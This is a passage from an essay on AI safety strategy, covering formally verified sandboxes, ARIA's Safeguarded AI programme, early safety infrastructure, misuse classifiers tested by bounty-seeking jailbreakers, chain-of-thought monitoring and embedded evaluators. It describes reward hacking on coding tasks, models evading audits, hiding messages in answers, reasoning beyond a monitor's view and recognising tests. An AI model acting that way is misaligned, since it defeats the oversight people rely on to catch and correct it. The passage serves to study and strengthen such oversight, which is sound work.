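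Ammann's own treatment of hidden messages suggests that the share might be small. A hostile AI could hide something dangerous in an answer that meets the specification. To prevent this, she would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI could only give that answer or decline. But most useful tasks, such as writing a program or planning an experiment, have many acceptable answers. For these tasks, she suggests limiting the AI's choice among the answers, which would give weaker protection.

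### Proving the software around the model

These objections apply mainly to proofs about what a powerful AI system will do to the world. Proofs about the software and hardware around it are much more practical. For example, proving that a program in a sandbox cannot reach the network involves a limited amount of code with definite rules, rather than the human intentions, chemistry and billions of parameters involved in proving that a model will never help anyone build a weapon.

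DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this kind of proof between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles and hired professional attackers to break into them. The attackers had all the source code and documents but no physical access.

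The attackers first had six weeks to examine an ordinary quadcopter. They learned to take control of it in flight, shut out its operator and crash the operator's computer. The researchers then replaced its software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code could not misuse memory, which hackers often exploit, and that the quadcopter would ignore any message without the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks with the new version and failed to break in.

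In the next, harder test, the researchers added a camera application that ran on ordinary, unverified Linux software and gave the attackers complete control of that part of the computer. Only seL4 separated it from the flight controls. seL4 is a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not reach the rest of the computer or disturb the flight. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, passed the same security tests, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

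Fisher had led the programme and Launchbury also worked at DARPA, so neither is a neutral judge. But the attackers were trying to break the system, and their success with the original quadcopter shows they were capable.

An AI developer could confine an untrusted AI agent to the kind of compartment the attackers were in. Google DeepMind's second line of defence needs such compartments. The proof would hold whatever the agent's goals, so developers could rely on it without reading the agent's activations. But it would not cover what leaves the compartment. An agent is useful only if some of its work comes out, and people could still run its code elsewhere or follow its bad advice.

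The HACMS proofs also depended on assumptions, including that the hardware worked correctly, and jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. Research on compilers, which turn human-written code into machine instructions, shows where errors can survive. John Regehr and colleagues used random programs to find 325 bugs in various compilers, including a verified one called CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. In the verified middle section, six years of computing time turned up none of the kinds of errors that the same tests had found in every other compiler.

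The main drawback was the labour, as figures collected by Fisher and colleagues show.

| Verified software | Size | Person-years | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 | Its programs run 7% to 12% slower than those from a common compiler's two usual settings |
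| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of an unverified one |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% slower |

The seL4 team spent another nine person-years improving its tools. Experts were also scarce, with fewer than 5,000 worldwide, according to a 2006 estimate. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise engineers to verify only the parts that everything else depends on. They also recommend writing the code and its proof together, because verifying existing code is harder.

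### ARIA changes its plan

The largest attempt to turn guaranteed safe AI into working technology is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, David Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Researchers would use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper". Some models would help experts describe a real system and specify what was safe, and others would search for proofs. A further training process would produce an AI controller that was easy to verify. A small trusted program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller.

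The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a common doubt. The first would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, because sceptics thought nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. The second would develop the machine learning, to show that provably safe systems could compete with ordinary ones. The third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid, to show that organisations would adopt them.

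Dalrymple also hoped for an international agreement to use superhuman AI only inside such gatekeepers. He thought countries and companies might accept this if the gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

In 2025 ARIA opened a competition for the machine-learning work. Up to five teams would get three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and one non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million, according to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled the competition in November, shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the £18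 million was meant to develop would soon become available anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no winner, and when he mentioned this to a colleague, the colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately.

ARIA later dropped the next round of physical applications too. The agency explains on its programme page for *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan had relied on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, and that rapid progress had ruled this out. A gatekeeper around one company's AI gives little protection against somebody who can get equally dangerous AI that has no gatekeeper.

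Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the tools, which should now help large groups of AI agents produce verified software. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme will run until the end of 2027.

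Progress in AI had made proofs easier to produce, and so closer to ready, but it had also reduced the value of the original design by making a world of voluntary gatekeepers less plausible. The move to cybersecurity responds to both changes. It gives up part of what Dalrymple set out to achieve, because a secure power grid is harder for a hostile AI to attack but does not make the AI less hostile.

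### AI systems that write proofs

The new plan depends on how well AI can do the work that once took experts years. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that a computer could check. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that AI can now do similar work on software. In a 2025 benchmark, ordinary AI models received more than 12,000 specifications and had to write a program for each, along with a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Models have improved a great deal since.

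In early 2026, the team behind the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. The team proved that compressing and then decompressing a file with the new version always returns the original. This is better evidence of readiness than a benchmark score because zlib is real software that people depend on.

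Such proofs could greatly reduce the human work that verification takes. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11. If AI had done nine-tenths of the proof, people would have spent about half as much time on the proof as on designing and writing the software. Gekker and colleagues gave formal proofs a very low cost-effectiveness score, which would rise sharply if AI did most of the work, at least for proofs about software.

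AI has also made these proofs more valuable by making attacks easier. Ammann notes that Anthropic's models have reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs, but a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, while each patch fixes only one, which attackers can still exploit on systems that haven't installed the patch.

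Verified components still have to replace the old ones. The Lean team proved its theorem about a new version of zlib, so computers running the old version are no safer. Operators of power grids and water systems are slow to change software that works, and verified software may run more slowly. ARIA therefore asks its teams for a plan to get their software into use. It also hires a separate team to attack what they build in each eight-week cycle. Small, critical components are close to ready by this standard, while a proof that a frontier model is safe in general remains far off.

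### The specification problem

As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right properties to prove matters more. The zlib theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. By itself, the theorem also does not establish how the program handles a damaged file that an attacker supplies and no compressor produced. Engineers can prove further theorems about file size and damaged files, but someone must first identify those properties as worth proving.

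Some programs are easier to specify than others. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the original code requires. A microkernel's correctness can't be stated so briefly, which Fisher and colleagues think is partly why the seL4 microkernel took so much more work than the CompCert compiler.

Specifying harm is harder than either. Dalrymple's 2024 plan includes a sample specification, which in words is roughly

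probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing < 1 in 10,000

Each part of this involves a choice. The definition of "harmed" must cover injuries, and perhaps also debts or lost privacy. Because the AI is compared with one that does nothing, a grid controller breaks no rule by failing to prevent a blackout. But if it prevents the blackout by cutting power to one street, and somebody there is hurt, that counts as harm. Someone also has to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough, and whether it applies to a day or a decade.

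Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many different sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour, and collecting more data often doesn't settle which set is right. AI could help by drafting specifications and looking for cases where they give absurd results. But if the same untrusted AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can prove something worthless, and the proof checker will accept it.

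Ammann therefore expects human attention to shift from proofs to specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme develops software to show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in what they are about to approve. Another part funds six teams, with backgrounds including law, economics and philosophy, to study how society should choose and govern the specifications. This work is slow, and faster theorem-proving will not necessarily speed it up.

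### What to leave to later AI

ARIA's decision to cancel the machine-learning phase looks sound so far. Within months of the decision, general-purpose AI that someone else had paid for produced the zlib proof. If a specialised proof-writing model would take two years to build and general models would match it in 18 months, it would be obsolete before it was finished. There is less evidence that ARIA was right to cancel the rest of the work, such as modelling complex physical systems and training controllers that are easy to verify, because a proof about compression software has little bearing on either.

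By contrast, there are reasons to start on the tools early. If they also take two years and ARIA starts only when the better models arrive, those models will be available for two years without them. Later AI could perhaps build the tools faster, but people would then be relying on an untrusted system to build the checker meant to make trust unnecessary. Dalrymple also expects that if the open-source tools and examples are published early, AI companies will train new models on them, making those models better at using the tools.

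A funder deciding what to leave to later AI could ask whether general progress will soon supply it and whether people will be able to check the result. Proof search does well on both questions. But no program can check whether a list of things a power grid or an AI sandbox must never do matches what people wanted. Writing that list also takes long discussions with the engineers who run these systems, and those discussions can start before better models arrive.

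## Building cheap safety infrastructure early

Safety infrastructure consists of records, access, staff, tools and procedures that remain useful whichever safety technique later proves best. For example, a list of things an AI sandbox must never do will help anyone who later tests, monitors or verifies that sandbox. A stopgap, by contrast, is a measure that developers will discard when something better comes.

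Infrastructure that prevents no harm by itself can still be worth building, though a planner who scored measures only by the harm they prevent this year would give it a zero. In the earlier timing example, with a steady risk of 2% a year for five years, a stopgap that cut risk by 20% during a three-year wait prevented 1.2 percentage points of risk. Suppose the company had instead kept records that prevented no harm themselves but helped researchers finish the strong measure a year sooner. Since the strong measure cuts risk by 70%, an extra year of it would prevent 1.4 points.

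### Which measures will last

To tell infrastructure from a stopgap, a planner can imagine that the better method has arrived and ask what its users would still need.

If a reliable audit one day finds a hidden goal in a model that has worked inside a company for months, the company will urgently need activity logs to find out what the model did in that time. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework, its goals included keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. The records will remain useful even though the search tools will soon be out of date.

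Incident reports stay useful for a similar reason. Researchers mostly test audits on models with quirks they have planted, so each well-documented case of a model misbehaving on its own gives them a more realistic example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes incident response and disclosure in the company's safety plan, along with sandboxes, monitoring and filters.

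Access for outside evaluators is also infrastructure. The evaluators will replace their current tests, but they can keep the contracts, security checks and working relationships. When better audits are ready, the public will have more reason to believe them if someone other than the developer runs them.

Nearly everything else depends on the security of the model's weights. A thief with a copy can run it without the company's filters, logs or monitors, and can retrain it to remove safeguards inside the model. But strong security isn't cheap. According to a RAND report quoted by Anthropic, the highest level on RAND's security scale, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company can start with the lower levels.

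Misuse classifiers are partly a stopgap and partly lasting infrastructure. Anthropic has already replaced its first one, but it kept the testing method and much of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues even used a classifier of the older kind to label training examples for the first stage of the new system. Classifiers would still be needed after an audit of the model's goals, because some users would still want help with weapons.

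### The argument for building early

The argument has four premises, which are stronger for some measures than for others. One is that serious harm may occur before the better methods are ready. Amodei did not expect reliable scans of very advanced models until 2030 to 2035, and AI agents are already causing trouble. Dmytro Syzov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, wrote in October that new cases of agents exceeding their instructions had emerged every week or two since late August.

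Cheap early measures can work against a wide range of models that could sabotage a company's research or help someone make a weapon, but couldn't get past every check at once. A sceptic could object that these measures will be useless whenever dangerous AI arrives, because logs and filters won't stop it if it arrives soon, and better methods will be ready if it arrives late. That objection does not cover these models, but it does count against measures that work only on models too weak to do much damage.

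Another premise is that institutions take time to build. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Three years later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to its most capable internal models. In September 2026, there were still no standards for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this work.

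But institutions can appear quickly once companies want them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in evaluators, and that the company had signed agreements with four groups by 16 November. A planner might conclude that it is better to wait for a crisis and then act fast.

OpenAI could act fast because the groups already existed. One of them, the safety lab Apollo Research, had previously tested OpenAI's training against scheming, in which models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several such joint studies. Ord's point about serial depth applies here, since a company can hire ten evaluators at once but can't quickly give them three years' experience.

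Supporters of early building also argue that using a safety measure produces data and skill that research cannot. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking its first weapons classifier, one apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it. Researchers who studied the classifier alone would not have found this fault.

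This premise is weakest where safety matters most, because people learn from failures they can see. An attacker who hopes for a reward will report a successful attack, but a model with a well-hidden goal won't report its own successes. Control evaluations can supply some of the missing experience, but only with hostile models that the developers designed themselves. Experience will therefore probably improve classifiers faster than it improves checks for hidden goals.

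The last premise is that later methods will work with the infrastructure that already exists, but nobody knows what those methods will need. Interpretability tools, for example, read activations, and companies can't store many of those. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each producing 8,000 numbers for every word fragment. At two bytes per number, the activations for an answer that is 500 fragments long would fill about 640 megabytes, while the text would need about two kilobytes.

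The company can, at little expense, save the text and the exact version of the model that wrote it. Researchers can then run the text through the model again and recompute the activations whenever they have a better tool. The company may have to delete customers' conversations to honor its privacy promises, but it can keep records of training and of its own use of the model. It should save these texts and old models, not just summaries designed for today's tools.

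### Putting up bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, is the fullest statement of this approach. His plan applies to early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would fine-tune such a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and audit it several times during fine-tuning, using many methods at once.

If a check gives a warning, the developers look for the cause in the training data, the rewards or earlier versions of the model. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, correct the cause and try again. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it, inside the company and outside. If the same problem keeps returning, they change plans and try to explain publicly why they could not solve it.

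Claude 3.7 provides a small example. Tests of partly trained versions showed that the model was exploiting flaws in how its coding tasks were scored, so Anthropic adjusted the training. This reduced the problem, but Bowman concedes that the released model still took frustrating shortcuts.

The plan depends on the loop ending after a fairly small number of rounds and on a model that gets through being very likely to be sound. Bowman defends the second prediction by arguing that a bad model would have to evade very different checks at once. It would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internal features or its written reasoning, and tell real opportunities to do harm from many staged ones. He thinks half a dozen well-built checks could catch any model that isn't much more capable than people. His argument requires each check to work reasonably well, so the audit results published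 since then are a reason for caution.

Bowman acknowledges that repeated retraining selects for models that evade the checks. He says the danger depends on how good and how varied the checks are, and on how likely bad models are in the first place. He guesses that developers might run thousands of rounds without doing much damage if they have excellent versions of all the checks, but that even a handful of rounds could lead to failure if they have only two or three.

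A developer who needs many attempts to pass its safety checks should trust the final pass much less, even if retraining has not weakened the checks. Suppose the checks together miss 10% of bad models and never flag a good one. If training produces a bad model 10% of the time, most developers will pass on the first attempt, and only about 1% of the models that pass will be bad. If training produces a bad model 90% of the time, developers will need about five attempts on average, and 47% of the models that pass will be bad. Bowman suggests adding new checks late in the process, which helps because developers have not yet selected models for passing them.

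Warnings can also be ambiguous. A test may show bad behaviour without showing whether it was a mistake or part of a pattern, and interpretability tools lose information when they turn activations into concepts such as "goal". Bowman would respond whenever well-informed experts came to believe that a model was less well aligned than expected, or had a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. He would also let the response depend on whether competitors were taking greater risks. This is realistic, but it gives a company in a close race a reason to treat every warning as minor. The company could guard against this by writing down, before training, which results would make it stop.

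The plan may fail altogether with more capable models. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. Bowman hopes that by then earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. That would work only if the checks had been good enough to make those systems trustworthy.

He recommends testing the whole set of checks before relying on it. One team, with full knowledge of the checks, would try to build a misaligned model that passes them all and then takes a fake harmful action. If the team succeeds, the checks are probably inadequate. If it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in many ways and the team will have tried only a few.

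### What misuse classifiers have achieved

Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which it built partly to satisfy its own safety framework, are the best-measured example of early deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Staff wrote a "constitution" listing in ordinary English what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allowed explanations of school chemistry but not help with buying restricted chemicals.

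A model without the usual safety training then wrote example questions and answers for each item, and other software varied the wording. Anthropic used these examples to train one classifier for questions and another for answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. When a new danger appears, staff can change the list and produce new training examples.

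Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

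The researchers then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons and tested it with computer-generated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. This version refused few harmless queries and needed almost a quarter more computing power. The human testing, however, was done on the earlier version.

Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack four systems. They recorded a serious vulnerability when a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

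| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that judges both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with the stronger classifier used only when needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
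| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Compute use fell almost thirtyfold, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the final version had been no safer than the previous generation, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed during the series, which makes the vulnerability rates harder to compare.

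The results do support combining checks that fail differently. The probe reads the model's activations, while the other classifiers read text. Its scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two text classifiers, and cost less to run.

These figures measure how well the classifiers resisted testers, and nobody knows how much real harm the classifiers have prevented. The number of users who seriously wanted a weapon and would have succeeded with Claude's help may be very small. The classifiers are good evidence that early use can make a safeguard cheaper and probably stronger, but weaker evidence of how valuable it is.

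### Reasoning that people can still read

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is also ready now, but unlike a classifier, it may stop working because of progress in AI. This gives developers another reason to use it early.

The reasoning is informative because a model can do only a limited amount of computing for each word it writes. To solve a long problem, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as a person does with long division. It would probably need to do the same to work out a complicated plan to deceive its developers. Bowman expects readable reasoning to strengthen several of his checks, though he thinks today's models produce it only to a limited extent. His argument that a bad model could not evade every check also assumes that models won't do much more reasoning without writing it down than they do now.

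Later training methods could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, even if nobody intended it. Developers mostly reward correct answers, so the reasoning only needs to be useful to the model. If they also reward short reasoning to save money, the model may develop a shorthand that people can't follow. Training a model to satisfy the monitor that reads its reasoning would also make that reasoning unreliable as evidence.

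A more drastic change would be to let models reason in activations instead of words. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 8,000 activations with 16 bits each can hold up to 128,000 bits. If developers learned to train such models well, the models might reason faster, but a monitor would have no written reasoning to read. Interpretability tools might recover some of the meaning, but current ones are much less reliable than reading text.

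A delay uses up a larger share of a measure's useful life when that life is short. If models' reasoning stays readable for three more years, a company that takes a year to build a monitor loses a third of the time in which it could have used one. For a classifier that would stay useful for ten years, the same delay would lose only a tenth. A company that starts late also misses the chance to save readable reasoning from today's models, which researchers could use to check later tools against what a model wrote.

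To make the period longer, the company can keep the monitor's verdicts out of training and measure readability whenever it changes its training methods. It might give the model a secret task that requires several steps of reasoning and count how often a monitor notices. It could also reword the reasoning without changing its plain meaning and ask the model to continue. If the answers get worse, the original wording probably carried information that people can't see.

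If a new method makes a model 10% cheaper to run but halves the monitor's success rate, the company should weigh that loss against the savings. A competitor might ignore the loss, so a company that rejects the method may not hold out for long.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Readable reasoning is more useful to the public if someone outside the company can see it. In late 2026, AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators, who belong to an independent organisation but work inside the company, with access to its people, records and unreleased models.

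Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses too much. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise when outsiders are testing it.

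In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Under the terms Syzov quotes, six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

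METR published its first high-access assessment in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

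The work also revealed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company privately put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

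Outsiders could not have learned this by testing a finished model, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms describe.

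OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether such subversion shows up in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work.

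*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning from a handful of models and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it breaks the promise, but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

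Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo worries most about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so a serious warning could still reach people with some power to act. The public might not learn of it until the model is released, if at all.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but METR's November reports show that an evaluator without legal powers can still publish conclusions that embarrass its host. We don't yet know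 whether a company would accept a conclusion that delayed a profitable model.

For now, embedded evaluators are best at finding faults in how a company behaves, such as a misleading public estimate, a monitor with gaps or an alarm nobody followed up. They are much worse at establishing that a model has no hidden goals, because they depend on the same immature tools as the company's own researchers. If better audit methods are developed, they will already have the access they need to use them.

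The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may spread some of these practices. Anthropic, which signed it, reports that the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An outside auditor is freer to object than a company's own safety staff, but sees only what the contract allows. OpenAI presents its programme as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. A company may therefore be able to keep the pledge without giving evaluators access close to an employee's.

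## When an early measure crowds out a better one

If AI companies and governments settle on one kind of safety audit in the next few years, they may still be using it long after someone invents a better one, because switching has become difficult. This is called lock-in. An early measure can also create false assurance, when people trust it too much and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. And it can divert money and talent from work that would have done more good.

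Any of these could make a useful measure harmful overall. In the earlier timing example, the break-even delay was 1.2 years, so a rule that kept the weak measure in place for two years after the strong one was ready would lose more than the weak measure had gained.

### How a head start becomes lock-in

Many technologies improve as more people use them, because makers learn from experience and other firms build compatible products. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this could trap buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce his numbers for the benefit a buyer gets from technology A or B:

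| Previous buyers of that technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Benefit from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first buyer gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so chooses A. The eleventh would get 11 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has used B yet. The gap keeps growing, so every later buyer chooses A. After 100 purchases, A is worth 20 to the next buyer. B would have been worth 34 if all 100 had chosen it instead, but the next buyer would be its first user and get only 4.

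A safety test could become entrenched because companies collect past results to compare with new ones, engineers write software for the test, and regulators learn what its scores mean. A rival test starts with none of this, even if it would be better after the same amount of work.

To show that a test is locked in, someone would have to identify a better test that people know about and show that they reject it because switching would be difficult or expensive. If they have good reason to doubt that the new test is better, keeping the old one may be sensible.

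### The light-water reactor

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) used this theory to explain why most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry heat away. Other designs use heavy water, gas or liquid metal. In the 1950s nobody knew which design was best. A 1954 review of American studies estimated that electricity from two light-water designs would cost 0.64 and 0.68 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 for a fast breeder reactor and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor. The reviewer noted that even the gap between 0.64 and 1.03 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

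The US Navy wanted reactors for submarines and put most of its effort into light-water designs. By the end of 1960, shipbuilders had launched 13 nuclear ships and were working on 33 more. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted more research before anyone built a civilian power station at Shippingport, but did not get its way. The Navy's suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, then offered light-water power stations at fixed prices and bore any unforeseen costs. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965.

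Each station made the next one easier to build. According to one estimate that Cowan cites, completing the first reduced the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second reduced it by another 4%. American subsidies helped the design spread in Europe, because they covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Buyers were also confident in large reactors before anyone had much experience running them. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, but the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was too well established to displace.

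Cowan considers light water inferior, partly because heavy-water reactors had better operating records. But he acknowledges that these records do not account for differences in regulation, and that light water looks much better when each country counts equally.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is hard to show that people are stuck with an inferior choice. An early choice can last for decades without being worse than the alternatives, or it can turn out worse even though nobody could have known that at the time. They count a worse outcome as a market failure only if people knew, or could have found out, that something else was better and had a workable way to get it. They expect such failures to be rare because the owner of a better technology can attract early buyers with low prices and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, the owner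 of B could pay the first few buyers to choose it.

Their main example is home video. Sony's Betamax had a head start of about two years in the United States, but VHS soon overtook it because its longer tapes could hold a whole film or football game.

Puffert, in *Path dependence*, replies that most alleged cases of lock-in involve poor foresight, and that the losses can be large even if nobody was to blame. Whether people should have known better matters when judging their choice, but a planner choosing today mainly wants to avoid the loss.

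The reactor case is good evidence that one customer with an urgent, narrow need can determine what everybody else uses. We cannot tell from it whether another design would have been better, because no other design had as much money and experience behind it. The Navy needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine, so the case does not show that it should have waited. If there was a mistake, it was adopting the same design for power stations before comparing the alternatives properly. Likewise, a government could be wrong to make a crude test a national standard even if an AI company was right to adopt that test for its next release.

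### Putting today's methods into law

Lock-in is more likely in law than in markets. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that the usual remedies may fail in law, because nobody can get rich by selling a better rule quite the way a company can by selling a better product.

Nuclear regulation may be an example. *Technology lock-in accidents*, a blog post on the history of reactors, describes how American regulators wrote their licensing rules around light-water reactors. A company developing a molten-salt reactor, which uses no water for cooling and so cannot have a steam explosion, expected to need at least ten years to get a licence. The post presents molten-salt reactors as much safer overall, which is disputed, but a long licensing process makes it harder to find out whether they are.

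Rules can also protect people who profit from an old technology. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert cites research suggesting that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other businesses owned many of the old wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways replaced them only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

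In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

Suppose a government had required AI companies in early 2025 to screen questions with one classifier and answers with another, as Anthropic's weapons filter then did. The rule would have looked reasonable because it copied the best-tested system available. Within about a year, it would have banned Anthropic's cheaper successor, which judges question and answer together. But if the government had waited for the ideal design, companies might have built their products without any filter and then resisted adding one.

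Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A government can follow this advice by requiring protection early without specifying the design. For example, it could require companies to keep successful attacks below a certain rate and let independent testers measure it. This works less well for hidden goals, because nobody can yet measure how many an audit misses in real models. The government might then have to require a specific method, and should plan to replace it.

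### Taking more risk because of a safety measure

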